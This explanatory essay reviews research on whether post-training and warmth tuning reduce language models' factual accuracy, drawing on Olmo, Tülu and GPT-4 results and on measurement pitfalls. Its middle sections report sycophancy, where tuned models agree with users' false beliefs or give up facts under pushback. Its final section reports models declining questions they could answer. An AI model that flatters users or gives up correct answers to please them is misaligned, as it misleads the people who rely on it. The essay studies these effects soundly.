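Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that Zhou and colleagues had tested the hypothesis mainly on chat, where style matters a great deal. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems. On new problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' replies using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA copy's replies 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o's strong preference for well-presented replies, even when they were wrong, makes it a poor judge of what a model can do.

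Raghavendra and colleagues also trained models on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000, in maths, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining facts. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here $b$ is a constant fitted to each curve. In maths and the fact-combining questions, formatting errors had mostly disappeared after the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept declining as the number of examples grew. They concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

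Their last experiment is the most relevant to factual knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended, and fine-tuned the model on a direct question about each event, with a reply that gave the event and the answer. They then tested the model on the same direct questions and on harder ones that required a further step. For example, a direct question was which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the harder one was who that artist's father is. They repeated this with a copy of the model that they had first trained to answer questions in several steps.

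| Model | Direct questions, before → after | Harder questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% → 65% | 12% → 37% |
| Copy trained to reason in steps | 32% → 81% | 27% → 55% |

The direct questions mostly test memorisation, since the model had trained on them, but the harder ones show that both models could also use some of what they had memorised. So SFT can teach a model facts that the training examples state. This is consistent with the claim by Zhou and colleagues, which they qualified with "almost entirely". But it weakens the argument that fine-tuning never changes the weights that store facts, and if an update can add a fact, it can presumably damage one too.

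The copy trained to reason answered 32% of the direct questions before it was given any information about the events, four times as many as the base model, although its training contained nothing from after the cutoff. Some of the answers must already have been available or guessable, so a base model's score on direct questions can evidently be a poor measure of what it could answer.

### Restating the hypothesis as the length of a program

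Some of this dispute is about definitions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that the original paper never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Raghavendra and colleagues, and the Olmo 3 researcher Nathan Lambert in 2025, took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible score, and showed that this is often false. A supporter could reply that the hypothesis was never about reaching the best possible score, and without definitions nobody could settle the dispute.

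Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose to measure how much information one must add to a model before it does a task well. A computer program that solves school maths problems from scratch would have to be very long, because it would need to handle ordinary English as well as arithmetic. A program that can call on a pretrained model might be very short. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score:

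$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the required score, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ is a program with access to those weights. The hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a long program without the model but only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no cutoff for "short" and instead plot the best score they can reach at each program length.

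Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs out of prompts, compressed training examples or small sets of added weights like those of LoRA. The length includes these, but not the model or the standard software that runs it. They used early checkpoints of Olmo 3 and of a smaller open model, SmolLM3, taken after the main stage of pretraining.

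Very little information was enough to raise the models' scores substantially. On the maths problems, none of the three pretrained models scored above 29.6% without added information. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, the length of a short paragraph) raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3's score to 72.2%, and a program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. On English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo 3's BLEU score from 22.63 to 34.43.

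This fits both views, since a short program gets a model most of the way to its best score, as Zhou and colleagues would expect, while the remaining points can take far more information, as Raghavendra and colleagues found. Post-training matters here mainly because it makes programs unnecessary. The pretrained 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 needed about five million bits to reach its best maths score, whereas after post-training anything beyond 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. Part of that may be due to practice, since the post-training data for both families included training examples for the maths test.

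Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, had defined superficial knowledge differently, as whatever a base model can gain by adjusting only its final layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for tokens. Such adjustments reproduced most of alignment's effect on safety but fell short of the aligned models on maths and TruthfulQA. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this method produces programs that are neither short nor very accurate. They also see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if adjusting the final layer is enough to bring it out. That seems right, because a model can contain a fact that it gives only when prompted differently.

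The main tasks were maths, translation and instruction following, so none of them tested recall from memory. Testing facts would need more care, because a 150-kilobyte program cannot list the answers to all possible maths problems, but it could list 40,000 names and dates if each took 30 bits to store. A short program would therefore be evidence of stored knowledge only if it also worked on questions whose answers had not been used to build it.

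With that precaution, the definition suggests a good test of the view. When an assistant scores below its base model on closed-book questions, researchers can look for the shortest program that brings the score back up on fresh questions. If a few hundred bytes are enough, the assistant had kept the facts. Dou and colleagues' closed-book practice was one such attempt and failed, but another program might succeed.

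### Early models whose scores held up

The other main evidence for this view is that test scores often stay about the same after alignment, and sometimes improve. The first such results come from models that are now historical.

Askell and colleagues tested models on two Python programming benchmarks, with and without their prompt of fictional conversations. The prompt made small models worse, presumably by confusing them, but made the models with 13 and 52 billion weights noticeably better. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size. Changing the format of the questions affected those scores much more than the prompt did.

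A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it cannot erase knowledge. These results show that large models can be prompted to act as helpful assistants with little loss in performance. The view requires this to be true, but the results barely test the view itself. Askell and colleagues also trained models to predict, without the prompt, what they would have predicted with it. This training does change the weights, and it too lowered Lambada scores only slightly.

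A few months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern with actual RLHF. Small models scored lower on standard language tests after the training, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher when the prompt contained no worked examples. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) reported a negligible drop in MMLU score for DeepMind's assistant Sparrow.

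The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On the multiple-choice parts of a large set of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. Some individual scores changed more, with SAT Writing falling from 90.9% to 84.1% and GRE Quantitative rising from 57.5% to 67.5%. These two tests have about 40 questions each, so the changes amount to three or four answers and don't mean much. The average is more reliable, but the exams test reading, reasoning and writing as well as factual knowledge.

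### Stage by stage in open models

Some developers now publish a copy of the model after every stage of training, so researchers can follow the change more closely. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) gives scores for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and for Tülu 3, an earlier open post-training recipe that starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. Each model answered plain multiple-choice questions in its usual format, without worked examples. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

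| Model and test | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, MMLU | 56 | 56 | 58 | 57 |
| Tülu 3, MMLU | 64 | 63 | 63 | 64 |
| OLMo 2, ARC-Challenge | 68 | 77 | 77 | 76 |
| Tülu 3, ARC-Challenge | 77 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| OLMo 2, TruthfulQA | 38 | 45 | 47 | 45 |
| Tülu 3, TruthfulQA | 41 | 50 | 49 | 48 |

These figures include the step from base model to assistant and show no sign of a tax. The MMLU scores are based on 1,140 questions, so a difference of a point or two could be due to chance. OLMo 2 gained nine points on school science from SFT, probably because the base model already contained many of the answers but responded poorly to bare questions, rather than because SFT taught it that much science.

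The Olmo 3 report by Ettinger and colleagues lets readers compare results on MMLU with results on PopQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. The table shows the change in points from each stage to the next, for the Instruct assistants and for the Think models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

| Model | MMLU, SFT to DPO | PopQA, SFT to DPO | MMLU, DPO to final | PopQA, DPO to final |
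|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | +2.0 | +4.2 | 0.0 | −6.6 |
| 32B Instruct | +2.9 | +4.8 | −1.0 | −3.5 |
| 7B Think | −0.1 | +3.9 | +3.0 | −1.0 |
| 32B Think | −0.1 | +3.9 | +0.2 | −5.1 |

MMLU scores never fell by more than a point. PopQA scores rose in all four models during DPO and fell in all four during the reinforcement learning that followed. When Ettinger and colleagues extended reinforcement learning for the larger Think model from 750 steps to 2,300, its MMLU score gained another point and its PopQA score lost another. The 7B Instruct model lost nearly a third of its correct PopQA answers in a stage that left its MMLU score unchanged, so checking only MMLU would have missed the loss.

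That weakens the claim that alignment leaves factual answers unchanged more than it weakens the claim that the models still have the facts. DPO is unlikely to have taught four models hundreds of obscure facts each, although the preferred replies did come from stronger models. It probably made them better at recalling facts they already had, and reinforcement learning may then have undone some of this improvement. Researchers usually score PopQA by looking for the right name anywhere in the reply, so a model can gain or lose points just by mentioning more or fewer names. *Represented but misread* (2026), which follows OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus through their stages of training, argues that post-training changes how models turn what they represent into answers.

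SimpleQA would be a harder test of recall, but the scores of models this size are too low to fall much. The 7B Instruct model scored 3.3% without a search tool.

Assistant-style examples don't seem to be harmful in themselves. Ettinger and colleagues tried a late phase of pretraining on 100 billion tokens with and without instruction data and reasoning traces, keeping the total the same. The model trained with them scored higher on every group of tests, including 68.1 versus 66.7 on the group in which most tasks require the model to write its own answer. However, the instruction data was mixed with a great deal of other text.

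Olmo Hybrid, a newer model from the same developer, complicates the idea that post-training only brings out what is already there. Ai2 (2026) released this 7-billion-weight model in March. It has a different architecture and reached Olmo 3's MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer pretraining tokens. If alignment changed only style, this advantage should have carried over to the assistant. According to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, the advantage was less clear in the assistant. Its tentative explanation is that the new base model learns differently when trained on the replies that stronger models wrote for its predecessor. Raghavendra and colleagues, however, found that base models which started ahead on a task stayed ahead at every amount of fine-tuning. The base model therefore matters a great deal but doesn't fully determine how good the assistant will be.

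### Recognising an answer and recalling it

MMLU scores can stay level while PopQA scores fall because picking an answer from a list is easier than producing it. Suppose the base model gives Marta Quill, who designed the lighthouse, a probability of 0.6 and Tom Ferrand 0.1, and tuning changes these to 0.3 and 0.4. The assistant now answers the open question wrongly. But if a multiple-choice question offers Quill and three architects to whom the model gives almost no probability, it still picks Quill. It would get that question wrong only if Ferrand were on the list or Quill's probability had fallen much further.

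Ettinger and colleagues showed how large this effect can be in base models. They asked each model two sets of trivia and search questions, both with and without answer options.

| Base model | MMLU | Jeopardy, options | Jeopardy, no options | Natural Questions, options | Natural Questions, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 89.5 | 70.8 | 66.3 | 37.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.9 | 86.9 | 60.4 | 69.4 | 32.6 |

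Olmo 3 scores more than ten points below its predecessor on Jeopardy questions without answer options, but less than three points below with them. On Natural Questions, it scores higher than its predecessor with options and lower without them. It also scores higher on MMLU. These are two different base models, not one model before and after tuning, and Ettinger and colleagues attribute Olmo 3's weaker general knowledge to their emphasis on science, maths and code. But the comparison shows that a model can be clearly worse at recalling facts and still score about the same or better on a multiple-choice exam. Most of the evidence that alignment does not reduce factual knowledge comes from such exams.

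Average scores can also hide losses behind gains. Tuning can easily produce gains because base models fail some questions only for lack of a suitable prompt, as OLMo 2 seems to have done in school science. If tuning fixes a hundred such failures but damages the model's knowledge of a hundred other facts, the average stays the same. Detecting the damage requires comparing the answers question by question.

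## The view that friendlier models give up accuracy to please

On this view, an assistant that names Tom Ferrand instead of Marta Quill may just be agreeing with the user. Post-training leaves most stored facts intact but teaches the model to produce replies that people like, which aren't always the correct ones. If so, errors should be most common where the truth would contradict or disappoint the user. Accuracy on plain trivia questions should hardly change, because they give no sign of what the user hopes to hear.

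Preference optimisation could easily make models less accurate, since the people who rate replies may enjoy being agreed with. The best-known study of the problem is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma and colleagues (2024). According to the summary in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), they found that raters often prefer replies that match the user's stated view, and that training a model to earn high ratings can make it less truthful.

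In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, over concerns that it had made the model more sycophantic. The episode shows that changing a model's personality can make it more sycophantic, but not how the change affects its factual accuracy. Sycophancy persists in newer models. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate facts when users pushed back.

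### Making five assistants warmer

The main evidence for this view comes from an experiment published in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reasoned that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns warmth from their writing might also learn to contradict users less.

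The researchers took 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies from ShareGPT, drawing equally on factual, creative, technical and other kinds of request. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every reply to sound like a close and supportive friend while preserving its meaning and factual content. They then checked 50 randomly chosen rewrites against the originals.

They then used SFT to train five assistants on the warm replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. All five were 2024 models that had already been post-trained, so the experiment measures the effect of extra warmth on a finished assistant. They trained the four open models with LoRA, while OpenAI's fine-tuning service updated all of GPT-4o's weights.

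Ibrahim and colleagues measured a reply's warmth by using GPT-2, a small language model, to compare how likely the reply was after phrases such as "My friend said" and after phrases such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the tuned models warmer. The warmth scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested each model after two passes.

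The test questions included 500 each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that the researchers reworded as queries about a relative. Another 125 concerned conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers against a reference. The researchers also repeated the questions with added remarks about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the model or the stakes, both with and without a false belief such as "I think the answer is London".

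In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), a user asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. An original model replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and told the user that many people believe he did escape.

### From 7 points to 30

On questions without added remarks, the warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. To estimate the overall effect, Ibrahim and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

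$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 w + \text{(test)} + \text{(model)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer, and $w$ is 1 for a warm model and 0 for an original. The last two terms allow for some tests being harder and some models being better. The estimate of $\beta_1$ was 0.427, so warmth training multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.5. That would raise an error rate of 4% to 6%, and one of 35% to 45%. The average increase was 7.43 percentage points.

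The accuracy gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and to 11 points when they stated a false belief. Comparing both models on the same messages is important because personal details can also lower ordinary models' accuracy. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that details about the user that were irrelevant to the question typically did so.

The abstract nevertheless gives the increase in errors as "+10 to +30 percentage points", which doesn't describe the average result. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), breaks the results down by model, though its figures differ slightly from those in *Nature*. The table shows how many percentage points higher each warm model's error rate was, averaged over the four tests.

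| Model | Plain question | With a false belief | With sadness | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Llama-8b | 0.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Average | 6.8 | 8.6 | 11.3 | 14.7 |

On plain questions, only Mistral-Small's gap reached 10 points. The largest gap, near 30 points, was for Qwen-32b when the user was both sad and mistaken. Across all the kinds of message tested, about a third of the gaps were 10 points or more, mostly from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. The 11-point figure for false beliefs is higher than the 8.6 in the table because it also covers messages with emotional and other remarks.

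The range of 10 to 30 points therefore describes the larger effects, but the University of Oxford presented it as the general result. The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement, by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), described the models as "up to 30% less accurate". A fairer summary would be that friendlier models lose about 7 points of accuracy on plain questions, though the loss varies widely between models and is often larger when the user is sad or mistaken.

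### Checking that warmth was the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further analyses.

They first tested general ability, and the warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o's MMLU score also fell from 84.3% to 82.2%, a small drop but one that chance would not easily explain. Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.

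The researchers then checked whether reply length explained the effect. The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters, and the original models' replies averaged 877. GPT-4o graded the replies and was told to accept one if any part of it matched the right answer, so longer replies had more chances to be marked right. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

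The strongest control was "cold" fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, depending on the model and the kind of message, and were consistently lower than the warm models' rates. GPT-4o had written the cold replies by rewriting the warm ones, so if the warm rewriting had introduced factual mistakes, the cold models would probably have learned most of them too.

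The cold models suggest that fine-tuning on these conversations does not by itself explain the loss of accuracy, but the control is imperfect. It left out Mistral-Small, the model with the largest loss on plain questions. GPT-4o's cold training used a lower learning rate than its warm training because the higher rate made the cold training unstable. Ibrahim and colleagues also acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

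Finally, they asked for warmth in a system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before the user's message, without changing the weights. This also tended to lower accuracy, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. In the 2025 figures, Qwen-32b's accuracy fell by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70b's accuracy rose by 4.4 points on plain questions and barely changed when the user stated a false belief.

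The warm prompt didn't change the model's weights, so Qwen-32b's losses with it must come from how the model answers. In Llama-70b, the warm prompt helped with plain questions, while warm fine-tuning made the model 4.8 points worse. A friendly manner alone therefore doesn't seem to explain Llama-70b's loss from fine-tuning.

Excluding refusals, as the researchers did on every test except the disinformation one, may also have inflated some gaps. Llama-70b declined 633 of 14,000 medical queries before warmth training and 50 afterwards, according to the counts in Ibrahim and colleagues' 2025 version. If the original model declined mainly questions it would have got wrong, the warm model would look worse because it attempted them. But this could add at most about 4 points to Llama-70b's error rate on that test, and it can't explain Mistral-Small's results, because that model declined more often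 after warmth training.

### Errors with nobody to please

The steady MMLU scores are weak evidence that the models kept their knowledge and used it differently, because MMLU scores can stay level while recall gets worse, as happened with Olmo 3. Here too, MMLU scores and accuracy on plain open questions moved independently. Mistral-Small's MMLU score stayed at 70.5%, yet its error rate on plain open questions rose by 15 points. Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU but almost none on plain open questions.

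Agreement with users' stated beliefs explains only part of the gap. Across all the kinds of message, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated the gap at 7.6 points when the user stated no false belief and 11.0 points when the user stated one. More than two thirds of the larger gap was therefore present without a false belief. For Llama-70b and Mistral-Small, adding a false belief to an otherwise plain question did not widen the gap.

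A broader tendency to please might explain some of the remaining errors. A user who asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina may seem to want an exciting answer, and TruthfulQA questions invite popular misconceptions. But pleasing the user does not seem to explain why errors on TriviaQA also rose, by 4.9 points. One of its questions is which North African country Yves Saint Laurent was born in, and a user would have no reason to prefer a wrong answer.

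One explanation is that fine-tuning damaged the models' factual knowledge, but the training was very light. If each conversation counted as one example, two passes over the data made only about 200 updates, and in the open models these changed only small added matrices. Dou and colleagues needed millions of examples to cause a clear drop in Llama 2 7B's trivia scores. Llama-8b's lower MMLU score suggests that even light training can disrupt a small model, but the training could have damaged its exam-taking ability as much as its memory.

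A friendly manner might also lower accuracy for a reason unrelated to agreeing with the user. People chatting with a friend are often vague or careless about details, and a model that imitates them may imitate this too. Qwen-32b's drop in accuracy with the warm prompt fits this explanation.

Another possibility is a mismatch between training and testing, since the models were trained on conversations of up to 20 turns but tested on single questions. Sampling may also have added errors, because the open tests used a temperature of 0.8, which let the models choose less probable words fairly often. If tuning lowered the probability of "Algeria" from 0.9 to 0.7, the model would give more wrong answers even though the correct answer was still the most probable one. The MMLU test used a temperature of 0.2, which makes such errors much rarer.

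Two further tests would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could fine-tune a copy of the model on the same conversations with their original replies, and ask the warm model for terse, neutral answers. The table shows what each explanation predicts for plain questions.

| Cause of the errors | Model tuned on the original replies | Warm model asked for terse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any tuning on these chats damages facts | More errors | Errors remain |
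| Chat training suits quiz questions badly | More errors | Most errors disappear |
| A warm manner makes answers less accurate | Few extra errors | Most errors disappear |
| Learning the warm manner damages facts | Few extra errors | Errors remain |

The gap could have several causes at once, and if asking for terse answers didn't help, that wouldn't prove the model had lost the facts. Using each model's most probable answer instead of a random sample would also show how much of the gap comes from sampling.

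The four further analyses in the *Nature* paper include neither test in the table. Cold fine-tuning comes close to the first test, and its results favour the explanations that involve warmth. But a concise, direct style may itself help a model answer factual questions. Cold fine-tuning raised Llama-70b's accuracy on plain questions from 78.3% to 85.4%, and 1,617 general conversations are unlikely to have taught it that many answers. If the style raised accuracy while the fine-tuning itself lowered it, the two effects could have cancelled out in the other cold models.

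### Tuning on the original replies

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. Using a larger set of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, they fine-tuned two copies of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, one on the original replies and the other on warm rewrites. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

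| Model and test | Before | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1, TriviaQA | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Qwen3 8B, TruthfulQA | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1, TruthfulQA | 73 | 70 | 71 |

Scores fell in every case, even when the training data contained no warm rewriting. On TruthfulQA, training on the warm replies lowered scores no more than training on the originals. Shi and colleagues conclude that the drop comes mainly from the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, rather than from warmth.

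Their results still contain some evidence that warmth lowers accuracy. On TriviaQA, the warm copies of Llama and Qwen lost 4 points more than the copies tuned on the original replies, though the warm DeepSeek copy lost 9 points less. With 500 questions, a 4-point difference in a single model could be due to chance. Their experiment with GPT-4o-mini gave a clearer result, as a warm system prompt lowered its TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so neither damaged knowledge nor unsuitable training data can explain that drop.

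The two studies also aren't directly comparable. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, tested only small models, and made TruthfulQA a choice between two answers. Their control shows that tuning on the original replies can cause losses as large as those Ibrahim and colleagues attribute to warmth. Because of these differences, though, it doesn't show that such tuning would have harmed Qwen-32b or Mistral-Small in the *Nature* experiment.

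In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the same models on 4,803 examples closer to the tests, including maths, medical questions and safety, all with warm replies. TriviaQA scores stayed the same for Llama and DeepSeek and fell by 3 points for Qwen. These results may not show that a model can become warm with little loss of accuracy, because the models may not have become much warmer. On a test of replies to counselling questions, Llama's empathy rating rose by only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.81 after the warm ShareGPT training, and Qwen's fell.

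The warm models also didn't show the heightened sensitivity to emotion that Ibrahim and colleagues found. When Shi and colleagues wrapped trivia questions in emotional remarks, the original Llama's score fell by 4 points and the warm version's by 5. The original DeepSeek's score fell by 4 points and the warm version's by 1.

### Separating warmth from agreement

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to change a model's warmth and sycophancy separately. They used activation steering, which shifts the model's internal state in a chosen direction as it runs, without changing its weights. Steering Llama 2 7B Chat towards warmth raised its warmth score from 61.5 to 66.0 and barely changed its sycophancy score, which went from 85.0 to 84.5. Steering it away from sycophancy lowered its sycophancy score to 46.0, but also lowered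 its warmth score to 26.5.

In this model, increasing warmth didn't increase agreement, but reducing agreement made the model much colder. The first result is only weak evidence against a link, because warmth increased only slightly and the sycophancy score was already too high to rise much.

Steering can also affect factual accuracy and resistance to pressure separately. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering Gemma-3 along one direction made its answers more accurate but did little to stop it from changing them when users objected. Steering along another direction greatly reduced such changes but had little effect on accuracy. If warm models work similarly, training them to keep correct answers when users object might not fix their errors on plain trivia.

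Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm makes it less accurate. They suggest training on examples of people who disagree warmly but honestly, such as skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They also acknowledge that commercial developers may have better training methods, and that users may rarely share their feelings while asking a factual question. However, they trained on ordinary conversations, and a companion app might use far more emotional ones.

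Tests of newer models suggest that balancing warmth and accuracy is still difficult. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user pressure eight widely used models over five messages each. They scored sycophancy separately from whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings appropriately, since a model can comfort someone without accepting a false claim. The models tended either to give in or, when instructed to put accuracy first, to become cold and dismissive. These conversations test whether a model keeps a justified position under pressure, so they don't explain why warm models also get more plain trivia questions wrong.

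## Comparing what a model knows before and after tuning

Researchers test whether tuning made a model lose factual knowledge by asking it the same questions before and after tuning and comparing the answers. But tuning can also change how the model responds to a prompt, the form in which it writes an answer, and how readily it says "I don't know", and any of these changes can be mistaken for a change in knowledge.

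### Prompts, answer formats and repeated attempts

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2026) compares nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair consisting of one model before and after some stage of training. Both models in a pair got the same questions, but not always the same prompt. Base models got a few worked examples to show the answer format, and the testing program stopped them once they had answered, because base models tend to go on to write the next question. Assistants got no examples and received each question in their usual chat format, with instructions to reason step by step and finish with a line such as "Answer: B".

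These precautions made a large difference. Some of the base models had been further pretrained on code or maths, and these seemed to have forgotten a great deal when Harmon and colleagues tested base models in the chat format without examples. A coding model asked who was president of the United States might reply and then continue with program code, sometimes with the answer somewhere in the code. With worked examples, much of the apparent forgetting disappeared.

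Worked examples can also favour the base model, because they show it what the test setters count as a good answer, while the assistant must infer this from the question alone. On MMLU, by contrast, the assistants had the advantage, because they reasoned before answering and the base models did not. Reasoning helps with maths, and Calderon and colleagues found that strong models need it to recall many of the facts they encode. A fairer design would use practice questions to choose the best of several prompts for each model, then compare the models on the remaining questions. Khalil and Mourad came close to this by comparing the models' results using the wording that suited each model best.

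Some tests may have no fair prompt. A few examples of truthful answers in the prompt would teach a base model the behaviour that TruthfulQA measures, so Harmon and colleagues left that test out of every comparison involving a base model.

The next step is to extract the answers correctly. Test programs usually search a reply for a fixed pattern, such as a capital letter after the word "Answer". Harmon and colleagues found coding models that stored the right answer in a variable and printed it, and others that gave a number instead of a letter when the options were numbers. A pattern search can mark such replies wrong, so the researchers also used a language model to extract the answers. This mostly corrected a few extreme results and left the overall trends unchanged.

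Researchers need several answers to each question, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model names the right architect in 70% of attempts on each of 1,000 questions, and tuning doesn't change this. If researchers take one answer before tuning and one after, about 210 questions will go from right to wrong (0.7 × 0.3 × 1,000), and another 210 from wrong to right. If they take nine answers each time and count a question as right only if at least five are correct, each figure drops to about 89. Harmon and colleagues ran every test at least three times and averaged the results. Averaging makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove these false losses, because they occur in every run.

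Thede and colleagues avoided the randomness by having their models always choose the most probable next token. But this method can count a fact as lost when the model has hardly changed, for example if tuning lowers the probability of the right name from 0.51 to 0.49 and another name becomes the most probable.

### When the assistant declines to answer

Suppose a base model attempts all of 1,000 factual questions, and the assistant made from it declines some of them:

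| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| Assistant | 340 | 360 | 300 |

The 6-point fall in accuracy, from 40% to 34%, could be an alignment tax, but the assistant may still know all 400 answers. It would get these results if it declined 60 questions that it could have answered and 240 that it would have got wrong. It would also get them if it had lost 60 facts and declined only questions it couldn't answer.

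Accuracy on attempted questions rises from 40% to about 49% in both cases, so it can't distinguish the cautious assistant from the forgetful one. A better check is to ask the 300 declined questions again and require a best guess. The cautious assistant would get 60 of them right, while the forgetful one would get almost none. Researchers can also count how many previously correct answers became wrong and how many became abstentions.

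OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined only 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. An accuracy score therefore reveals little when abstention rates differ. These are two separate models, so the figures don't measure the effect of tuning.

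Training can raise or lower a model's abstention rate. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention research, reports that tuning on examples of appropriate abstention makes models better at it but can also make them decline too often. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that fine-tuning for reasoning made models worse at abstaining even as it made their answers more accurate. By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unattempted than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. Researchers therefore have to count abstentions in each study rather than apply a standard correction for caution. If an assistant guesses where its base model would have declined, a few lucky guesses can hide a loss of knowledge.

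The wording of the test also affects how often models abstain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models logic questions to mark as true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

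When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had declined. Guessing gets half of true-or-false questions right, so this score suggests that the models could work out about a third of the answers and guessed the rest. The researchers take the result as evidence that the models could answer the questions they had declined, but this is true of only some of those questions.

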